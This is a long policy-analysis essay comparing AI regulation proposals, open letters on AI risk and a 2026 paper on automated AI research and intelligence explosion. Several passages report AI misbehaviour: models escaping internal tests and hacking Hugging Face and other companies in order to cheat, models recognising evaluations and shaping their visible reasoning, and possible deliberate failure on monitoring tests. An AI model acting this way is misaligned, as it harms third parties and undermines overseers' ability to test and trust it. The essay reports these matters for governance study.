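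Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, agrees with Cohen and colleagues that developers should never build dangerous long-term planning agents, but objects to identifying them by how much training they received. Modern AI agents get much of their reasoning ability from computation they do while working on a task, after training, so two agents with identical training could differ greatly in what they can do. Osogami also points out that Cohen and colleagues don't say how much training makes an agent dangerous, even though it is the only specific criterion they suggest.

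Regulators can't easily fix this by adding a limit on computing during use. Many people can run copies of the same agent at once, and one run can store results for another to use later, so it is unclear what a regulator should count. Osogami would instead limit how many steps an agent may take without human approval. If experience shows that sequences of 99 actions carry very little risk, regulators could allow 100, and so on. An agent's actions are easy to count. But the proposal assumes that one more step adds little risk, and the last action in a long plan could be the harmful one.

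Developments since 2024 have strengthened the objection. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less computing than its predecessor in pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below a threshold some researchers had proposed for dangerous models.

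A fixed computing threshold also lets more capable systems through as algorithms improve. Bengio and colleagues reported that algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer would need only about one-sixteenth as much computing after three years to get the same result. To keep covering the same capabilities, a regulator would have to lower the threshold every year. The 2.5 figure comes from research on computer vision, so the right adjustment may be different for other kinds of AI.

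*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (February 2025) argues more broadly that nearly every major AI regulation assumes bigger pretraining runs are the main source of progress. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, offers a more modest defence of thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine. They want regulators to update the thresholds as the technology changes and to use other measures alongside them. That is a sensible use of a rough measure, but Cohen and colleagues need a more reliable measure, because under a ban it would determine what developers may build, and they don't trust the tests that would normally correct its mistakes.

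In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure for shared safety standards: pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed it as one measure among several but objected that it leaves out at least half of what matters, because it doesn't account for anything after pretraining. Kaplan's figures support this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876, but also a lower score, 137. A limit on pretraining loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

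### Policy that produces evidence

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025, Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues want policy both to rest on evidence and to produce it. Left to themselves, AI companies keep much of what they know private, so a government that waits for better evidence may not get it.

The article acknowledges that calls for evidence can be a way of avoiding action. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to exaggerate uncertainty about smoking, and fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change while their own reports predicted severe harm. The article also notes that fields differ in what they accept as evidence. AI policy has no settled standard yet, whereas health officials usually look for randomised trials or observational data, and economic officials also use theoretical forecasts.

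They sort the risks by how much is known, drawing on the first International AI Safety Report. AI already contributes to scams, sexual images made without consent, biased decisions and violations of privacy. There is only partial evidence for large effects on jobs, AI-assisted hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control, and experts make very different predictions about these risks.

Bommasani and colleagues make six main recommendations to policymakers:

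- **Testing before release.** Governments should encourage companies to test models themselves and with trusted outsiders. Both should disclose the conditions, including who paid the testers, how much time and access they had, whether they were free to publish bad results, and how the results affected the decision to release.
- **Disclosure.** Major companies should have to tell the public as well as governments about their safety practices and test results.
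- **Monitoring after release.** Governments should track the harms that AI causes, as a US cybersecurity agency does for cyber incidents. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a harmful event, who must report it and to whom.
- **Protection for outside researchers.** Many companies' terms of service forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which is what a researcher has to do to find out whether they work. The authors want a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for researchers who follow set rules and report what they find responsibly.
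- **Defences outside AI.** Governments should strengthen defences that would help even without AI, such as more secure software. Checks on companies that sell biological materials could stop an attacker no matter where the instructions came from.
- **Scientific consensus.** Governments should support bodies that help experts find out where they agree.

The consensus proposal recommends that governments find out exactly what experts disagree about, such as what would count as proof that a model makes biological weapons easier to build. An expert body would need to include a broad range of recognised specialists and be independent enough for outsiders to trust it. The proposal also recommends measuring marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines. Experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is in general might still agree on an experiment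 that measures marginal risk.

The article says much less about what should happen once the evidence arrives. It mentions if-then rules, which would let people agree on a response in advance even if they disagree about when it will be needed, but leaves the details to future work. If a test showed that a model made a biological attack somewhat easier, the article would help a minister decide whether to believe the result, but would offer very little advice on whether to block the model. The article is also less helpful where evidence comes too late. A government can improve its rules after a thousand scams, but it might not get a second chance after losing control of an AI system.

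### Position, actor and action

The three-part test from Ruhl and colleagues can be used to compare roughly how easily an official could use each article. The scores below are judgements, and another reader could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Article | Clear position? | Named actor? | Specific action? | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, May 2024 | Yes: developers must show that risk is acceptable | Partly: companies, funders and regulators, but no particular agency | Mixed: budget share and auditor access are specific, milestones aren't | High on budgets, medium on most other points |
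| Cohen and colleagues, April 2024 | Yes: ban sufficiently capable long-term planning agents | Partly: regulators, with no agency in the core proposal | Partly: a ban is specific, "sufficiently capable" isn't | Medium |
| Bommasani and colleagues, July 2025 | Yes: policy should use and produce evidence | Partly: mostly "policy-makers" | Mixed: the safe harbour is specific, "incentivize" testing isn't | Medium, and high on one US law |

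The exception in the last row is a recommendation that the Trump administration use the Evidence Act, which the president signed in 2019. The act already requires federal agencies to plan how they will gather evidence and to appoint an evaluation officer, so an official could start acting on the recommendation immediately.

All three articles lose points mainly for being vague about who should act. This may be partly deliberate. The May 2024 article has 25 authors working in several countries, including China, Britain, Canada and the US, and naming an agency in one country would have made it less useful to readers in the others.

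A higher score doesn't mean better policy, either. The ban on planning agents takes one sentence to state, but it would be the hardest of these proposals to enforce, and a regulator would have to set the threshold before knowing whom it would affect.

### Where the articles conflict

Bengio and colleagues and Bommasani and colleagues both favour outside testing, incident reporting, and agreeing on responses before the evidence is available. They disagree about what should happen in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues would make a developer without enough evidence of safety wait, while Bommasani and colleagues would usually let it release the model as long as it disclosed more and let others study it. Cohen and colleagues wouldn't let developers build sufficiently capable planning agents in the first place.

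None of these defaults suits every risk. Waiting a year for evidence makes sense if the better rule is likely to prevent more harm than the delay allows. This is often true of biased decisions or scams, where the harm is serious but people can usually measure it and change course. It is much less likely to be true of an irreversible disaster. A government could therefore follow Bommasani and colleagues on the more familiar harms and Bengio and colleagues on the most extreme ones. It would still have to decide which kind of risk a new model posed, and experts often disagree about that.

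The papers also differ on compute thresholds. Cohen and colleagues rely on the resources used in training because they don't trust tests. Bommasani and colleagues warn against relying entirely on training compute to decide which developers have to disclose more. If both groups are right, regulators have no single good measure and would need to combine several weak ones that fail for different reasons.

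The dispute over how much testing can show is partly about timing. Cohen and colleagues' argument applies to agents that can recognise a test, so its importance depends on whether current models can. Anthropic's recent results suggest that test recognition is becoming a practical problem. The company uses an automated score to measure how often its models behave in ways their developers don't want. According to IT之家, the score falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that the models are also becoming more aware of evaluations. The score alone doesn't show whether the larger models behave better or are better at noticing when they are being tested.

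Kaplan's warning deserves some weight because his company would benefit from the more flattering reading, but it is much weaker than Cohen and colleagues' argument requires. A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, and even if it does, it may not be planning to get deployed and then act differently. A developer could look for such a plan in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. But Kaplan also reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in that reasoning when asked to, which makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence.

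He would add other safeguards, including outside auditors who work inside the company, much as Bengio and colleagues had recommended in 2024. He would also delay a company's own use of a new frontier model to develop its successor, and test directly whether models can evade monitoring. This test has an advantage over watching for bad behaviour because a single successful evasion is clear evidence of the ability. A failure is much harder to interpret, since a model that could evade monitoring might also be able to fail on purpose.

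## How open letters and short statements are written, signed and released

People who draft an open letter need signatures rather than an editor's approval. Those they invite usually see a finished text and either sign it or don't, so the drafters have to guess which words will put people off.

### Drafting and recruiting

The Future of Life Institute wrote the March 2023 pause letter. Weeks before publishing it, the institute asked hundreds of prominent researchers and people in the industry to sign, according to *Why They're Worried*, a study of early signatories that Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote for an MIT course. The people the institute approached had no say in the wording.

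Scientists talked to people in both AI and computer security before drafting *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity* (October 2026), according to David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed it and was quoted in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. The letter's opening paragraph seems to reflect those conversations, as it acknowledges two views of recent break-ins by AI models. One is that the models need better alignment, meaning they should pursue the goals their developers intend. The other is that the developers were careless about security. The signatories want work on both, so an AI safety researcher and a security engineer who disagree about the main cause can sign the same text.

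Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. The companies may have influenced the statement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, wrote that he was sure their communications teams had fought over the wording, though he was guessing.

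At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere meet and agree on a statement at the end. A participant can ask for a sentence to be changed instead of refusing the whole text, which would be hard to do with a thousand people. At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists discussed deception by AI systems and the possible loss of human control, according to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Some scientists take part repeatedly. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

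Organisers of larger appeals try to recruit well-known people first, because their names attract reporters and reassure later signatories. Organisers can also choose which names readers see first. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list for *Pacing the Frontier* starts mostly with chief scientists and company co-founders. The October 2026 list is alphabetical, which puts Bengio 28th, though headlines still featured him and Hinton.

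On the evening *Pacing the Frontier* was released, its signatories included about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to estimates quoted by the commentator Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The estimates use staff numbers from LinkedIn, and the DeepMind figure is probably too high because some of the Google signatories work in other parts of the company. Zvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, who signed at a much higher rate. Many of the employees who didn't sign may never have been asked.

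### Checking and counting signatures

Anyone could add a name to the pause letter through a web form. Soon after the letter's release, the public list included Xi Jinping, China's president, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, though neither had signed. LeCun said publicly that he disagreed with the letter's premise. The institute kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones while its staff caught up on checking them. It said it had directly verified the names near the top of the list.

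A false signature can do more harm than a missing one, because it makes an opponent look like a supporter and gives critics a reason to doubt the real names. Publishing each signatory's job and employer makes the names easier to check. The October 2026 list gives a title, institution and country for each person, so a reporter can find most of them on a university website.

By the evening of 28 July 2026, 267 of the 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were anonymous, with only their employer shown. Outsiders can't check these signatures, so they have to trust that the organisers confirmed where the signatories worked. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" said he had signed with his real name, but the organisers used his pseudonym because they thought it would be "cooler".

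A signature count also needs a date, because organisers often leave a list open after release. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,224 signatories the day after release, according to Zvi, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign it, which limited its growth. The Statement on Superintelligence was open to the public and grew much faster, from over 1,500 signatories on 22 October 2025, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, to 50,000 by 20 November, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The earlier count better reflects whom the organisers recruited, while the later one mostly measures public interest.

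### Timing the release

Some organisers release a text when the people it addresses are meeting. The Global Call for AI Red Lines launched in September 2025 as national leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly.

Other statements come with their own news. The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence together with a US opinion poll. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release (Hardin, 2026), reports that 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence shouldn't be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His number seems to include everyone who didn't choose the status quo, possibly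 even people with no opinion, so the 64 percent is better evidence of support for the statement.

The statement was out by 22 October 2025, when SiliconANGLE (2025) and BetaKit covered it, although the press release is now dated 27 March 2026.

The two appeals of 2026 followed a security incident. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had escaped from an internal test and carried out the attack to cheat, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*.

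*Pacing the Frontier* came out 12 days after Hugging Face's announcement. At least one signatory, Walker Smith of Meta, mentioned the break-in as a warning sign. But the statement is about automated AI research, and its organisers may have started work on it before they heard of the break-in.

The link to the October letter is much clearer. By then Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real companies, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Meta had confirmed a similar break-in by one of its models. Two of the companies Claude broke into learned about it from Anthropic, which is a good argument for the mandatory reporting the scientists asked for.

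Organisers have little control over how the press describes a statement after its release. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to slow AI development later, if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported this accurately, but a CNN report, carried in 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), said the signatories had urged the US government to slow development so that safety measures could catch up. Some of them had signed only because the text didn't ask for that.

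### The appeals side by side

The table compares the main appeals from 2023 to 2026. The pause letter's count comes from Struckman and Kupiec, and the extinction statement's comes from TIME's *AI Experts Call For Policy Action to Avoid Extreme Risks*. For the Venice statement, Fortune (2024) reported three Turing Award winners and a dozen other scientists. The last column lists notable absences rather than refusals, because organisers rarely publish whom they asked and an absence isn't always a refusal.

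| Text | Organiser | Request | Signatories (date of count) | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | AI labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 50,000 (about May 2023) | Heads of leading AI companies, except Elon Musk |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | No specific action; reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | Over 500 (October 2023) | Yann LeCun |
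| Venice statement, September 2024 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | National authorities that register AI systems and agree on red lines, coordinated by an international body | About 15 (September 2024) | – |
| Shanghai statement, July 2025 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Measures to prevent and correct deception by AI and loss of control | Small invited group (July 2025) | – |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | French Center for AI Safety and partners | Governments should agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 | Over 200 people and 70 organisations (September 2025) | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk |
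| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Over 1,500 (22 October 2025); 50,000 (by 20 November 2025) | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Company employees, helped by Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI | The US should support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research | 1,134 (28 July 2026); 1,324 (2 August 2026) | Staff of xAI |
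| Letter on AI and cybersecurity, October 2026 | Academic scientists | Keep AI systems that can hack offline by default; create an international body for containment standards; report incidents to it and eventually publish them | 420 (13 October 2026); 499 (19 October 2026) | Yann LeCun |

### More detail, fewer signatures

Drafters have to balance how strong a statement is against how many people will sign it. Almost any expert could sign a statement that AI risks deserve attention, so a signature on it reveals very little about that expert's views. A signature on a request to halt AI training tomorrow would reveal much more, but far fewer people would sign.

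Adding requests to a letter can also reduce the number of people who sign it. Suppose a letter has five requests, and 80 percent of the invited experts accept each one. If their objections were unrelated and one objection were enough for an expert to refuse, only about 33 percent would sign. Dropping three of the requests would raise this to 64 percent.

The totals in the table can't be used to test this, because the organisers recruited from different groups. The Statement on Superintelligence makes one of the strongest requests and has one of the highest signature counts, but anyone could sign it. Following the same people from one text to another is more informative.

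According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Musk was the only leader of an AI company who signed the pause letter. Two months later, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the statement on extinction risk, as TIME reported when it was released. That statement described a more extreme risk than the pause letter did, but it didn't ask them to do anything. None of the three signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which would have stopped their companies from pursuing one of their main goals. In 2026 Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

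This fits the trade-off well, though company leaders are an unusual group. A pause would have cost them money and perhaps made them lose their lead over competitors, so a strong request may deter them more than it would a professor. Amodei may also have been more worried about the pace of AI research in 2026 than he was in 2023.

Zvi identifies three choices that made *Pacing the Frontier* easier to sign. Its drafters asked for preparation without asking for a slowdown now, avoided the words "pause" and "slowdown", and didn't spell out the worst dangers. He thinks they said about as much as they could without losing important signatories.

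Soares went through the text clause by clause and found it much too soft. He objected that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models that escape from tests and hack companies, while many signatories would mean AI that replaces humanity. Zvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and thought the ambiguity was deliberate. Soares would have preferred the text to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Zvi also preferred this version but thought that including the word "stop" would have lost many signatures.

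Neither of them could test this, but a comment from one signatory supports Zvi. An OpenAI employee who posts as @viemccoy was proud to have signed and said, "I'm not in favor of stopping". He might have accepted wording that included an option to stop that nobody planned to use, but he would have found it harder to defend.

Drafters can also combine a strong request with vague conditions. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a "prohibition" that could be lifted after "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". It doesn't specify who would judge the consensus or how much public support would be enough, so people can sign whether they expect the conditions to be met in five years or never. Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The political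 range of the signatories, from Steve Bannon to Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, would probably have been narrower if the statement had named an agency to enforce the prohibition.

The Red Lines call sets a definite deadline but leaves most of the content open. It gives examples of unacceptable uses and behaviour, such as AI systems that copy themselves without human intervention. It also suggests that countries could draft the lines, scientists could publish standards for checking them, and governments could eventually negotiate a treaty, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. Because the content is open, a former president can support the call without deciding exactly which behaviour to ban.

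The Venice statement is more detailed. Its signatories wanted each country to have an AI safety authority that would register the systems within its borders. The authorities would agree on red lines and warning signs, such as a system deceiving its creators, and an international body would coordinate their work, according to a news article reposted by Portside. The signatories also wanted a way for governments to discuss risks without making companies reveal proprietary information to competitors. Only about 15 people signed, but they were an invited group that had discussed the text, so the low count doesn't mean that many others refused.

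Specific recommendations don't always deter people from signing. The October 2026 letter made three fairly specific ones, and the number of signatories still grew from 420 to 499 in six days. Most are academics, who wouldn't have to pay for the stricter containment, and many are experts in computer security, where isolating dangerous software is ordinary practice. Disconnecting a system from the internet probably sounds much less radical to them than a six-month pause did to AI companies.

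Even this letter is vague about some of the harder decisions. The signatories want developers to start by keeping "cyber-capable" models offline, but they don't say how capable a model must be to count as one. They also propose an international body to set standards for models with internet access, but don't name the governments or organisations that should create it. By the three-part test for policy articles, the first recommendation has a clear actor and a fairly specific action, while the second lacks an actor.

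### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec found that many people signed the pause letter despite disagreeing with it, contrary to the trade-off's assumption that people refuse such texts. The two emailed the first 100 signatories whose addresses were public and nearly all the early signatories connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, of which 21 were interviews and the rest were short forms. The respondents came from five continents and included researchers, law professors and company heads, and they approved how the study represented their views.

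Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope that the six-month pause would happen. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected it. Some respondents thought a pause would be wise, but others thought six months was unrealistic or the wrong measure. Most didn't expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter warn about.

Some signatories disagreed with almost everything in the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". An anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

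They signed mainly because they thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted to say so publicly. Struckman and Kupiec sorted their hopes by audience:

- **Developers.** Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies an excuse to be cautious. Others doubted that it would have any effect on people who believed they were close to building AGI.
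- **Regulators.** The roboticist Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but that regulators would.
- **The public.** Several signatories hoped that a public appeal would bring attention to the risks. Their own worries included misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and environmental damage as well as loss of control.

Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, explained how someone could sign despite these differences. "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this," he said. He found that, on average, the letter matched what he believed.

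If most people sign this way, the calculation with five requests exaggerates how many signatures each extra request loses, because someone who likes a text's general direction may sign despite one objectionable sentence. But this also means that drafters can't make signatures more informative just by making a text more specific. The pause letter made a precise request and gave a precise length, and many of the people interviewed supported neither.

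The study is useful mainly because nobody else seems to have asked so many early signatories so soon. It is small, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge its sampling bias. People who had reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves than people who agreed. The institute had also contacted many early signatories personally, so they may have felt more pressure to sign than the thousands who found the letter later. The study includes nobody who refused to sign, so it is better evidence of what signatories will tolerate than of why people refuse.

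### What employees added to *Pacing the Frontier*

*Pacing the Frontier* let signatories publish a comment beside their name, so readers could see some of their disagreements directly. Seventy signatories had commented by the evening of 28 July.

A few wanted to go much further than the statement. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Luke Bennett of Anthropic saw nothing to lose from slowing down together. Francesca Surraco, also of Anthropic, wanted binding regulation immediately.

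Others wanted the option but didn't think it was time to use it. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic said the current pace wasn't yet dangerous. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the US to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

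Several doubted that pacing would work, or work well:

- Dawn Song of Meta wrote that it is very difficult to design and could do more harm than good if done badly. She called it a potentially extreme measure that might never be needed.
- Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American companies could coordinate fairly easily, but that competition with China was a much bigger obstacle.
- Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced work into private systems, where fewer outsiders could examine it.
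- David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown, but also worried that governments wouldn't manage to negotiate one in time.
- Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what "deliberately pace" meant.

These doubts resemble those of the people who signed the pause letter, but they conflict less with the text. A person who thought a six-month pause was a bad idea had to overlook the main request to sign in 2023. The 2026 drafters avoided much of the disagreement by making a smaller request. Someone could think that pacing might never be necessary, or might fail, and still sincerely ask the US to help find out how to do it.

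*Pacing the Frontier* also addresses a problem that signatories had raised in 2023. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely partly because companies didn't trust each other to stop. *Pacing the Frontier* makes nearly the same point about companies and countries, so its signatories asked a government to support an international effort instead of asking companies to act alone.

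Only about 6 percent of the signatories commented, so the comments don't show how common each view was. Most commenters also gave their names and employers, which may have discouraged criticism of their companies. Swante Scholz of Google nonetheless wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophic risks much more likely.

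## Institute papers and international assessments

Institute papers and assessment reports have room for much more evidence than a short statement or a policy article. The same people often write both papers and reports. A prominent institute paper from September 2026 had 22 authors, and six of them, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also worked on that year's International AI Safety Report.

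### The argument about automated AI research

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* appeared on 28 September 2026. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, at the University of Cambridge, published it, and GovAI lists it among its own publications. Besides Hinton and Bengio, its authors include Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

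By an intelligence explosion they mean an acceleration, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems already do much of the work of building AI, and their share is growing quickly.
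2. Once they match human experts, a company could run millions of copies.
3. The copies would build better systems, which would do still more research.
4. If this extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, progress keeps accelerating.
5. Governments would then have too little time to make rules, so they should prepare now.

The evidence that AI already does much of this work comes mainly from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote, reports that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

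The 26 percent is a rough measure. Anthropic compiled it from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The figure refers to the second-highest level, and no measured area had reached the highest. Anthropic also acknowledged that companies have no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

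The share of the work that AI does also doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast.

Outsiders can't easily check such figures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Even with access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

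The figure of millions of copies comes from dividing one number by another. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. The result is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an allowance for a tenfold error in either direction. The authors assume that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems. They also count computing power that OpenAI would otherwise use to serve customers.

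### Whether progress would keep accelerating

Adding researchers doesn't guarantee faster progress, because people usually make the easiest discoveries first. The supplement to the GovAI paper models this with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. A higher λ means that extra labour helps more, and a higher β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. If AI does all the research, the authors assume that E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if the ratio λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The authors call this ratio the returns to research effort, or r.

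The researchers Anson Ho and P. Whitfill estimated values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. With these averages, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next two take 3.4 and 2.6 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

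But nobody knows r precisely. The 90 percent intervals for the three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values below 1, at which progress slows down. If λ were instead 1.01 and β were 1.40, r would be 0.72, about the bottom of the first interval. Each doubling would then take 31 percent longer than the one before, and nine doublings would take about 12.5 years instead of 17 months.

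The authors also explain why the estimates could be biased. Computing power grew rapidly in the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more computing, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published in a field, which could bias the result either way.

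Other bottlenecks could stop the acceleration even if r is above 1. If useful experiments need computing power that grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion. The authors don't know whether experiments need this. Training runs can also take three months or more, while the third doubling in the calculation above takes only 2.6 months. Companies might get around this by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but the authors have no direct evidence of how far that would work.

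The authors conclude that an intelligence explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, but they do not predict one. Near the top of *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) wrongly reported them as saying that self-improving AI "will create" an explosion. Further down, Olson correctly reported that they considered it far from certain.

### Visibility, limits and preparation

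The most detailed proposals would help governments see what companies are doing. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems are improving, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. These numbers would help estimate r and determine whether computing power is a bottleneck. Companies would also report how they supervise internal AI systems and what goes wrong with them. Governments could place independent auditors inside some companies, much as the US nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants.

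In an earlier paper, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argued that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how much real research AI has automated. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The case for more reporting doesn't require a high estimate of r, since people who doubt that an explosion will happen could use the same data to support their view.

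The proposals for steering and constraining an explosion are more controversial. They include safety conditions for continued development, limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. Some tests would have to run on networks with no outside connection. Countries would share information about incidents, prepare ways to verify a future agreement, and clarify how they would deter a rival from a sudden scale-up. The authors warn that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except one it favours.

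To prepare society, governments would write emergency plans for mass job losses, international instability and loss of control. They would also give citizens tools to detect unlawful uses of AI, pay for medical defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, and make sure that their own AI systems obey the law. Many of these measures would be useful even if AI progress stayed at its current pace.

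Almost all of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) favoured transparency, but they disagreed over whether governments should set red lines. Academics were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion than company researchers were.

In the full paper, the authors mostly ask policymakers to "consider" each measure, while GovAI's web summary lists many of the same measures as ways to pursue urgent priorities. The summary also calls the limit on capability increases "a speed limit on capabilities growth".

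### What the authors gained and gave up

Publishing through an institute let the authors use figures from August and September 2026, which would have been old by publication if a journal had taken seven months, as *Science* did with the 2024 article by Bengio and colleagues. They could also include 92 references, a mathematical supplement and a long discussion of how their estimates could be wrong, little of which would have fit in the main text of a Policy Forum. *Science* had published an article on AI agents and the next intelligence explosion in March, so the topic wasn't an obstacle.

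They apparently gave up independent review. They thank four named people and many GovAI staff for feedback but mention no referees. Three of the four, Anson Ho, Tom Cunningham and Cheryl Wu, had co-written studies that the argument relies on. They were well placed to notice any misuse of their results, but less likely than a stranger to question the results themselves. A journal reviewer might also have asked the authors to move the wide intervals for r from an endnote to the main text.

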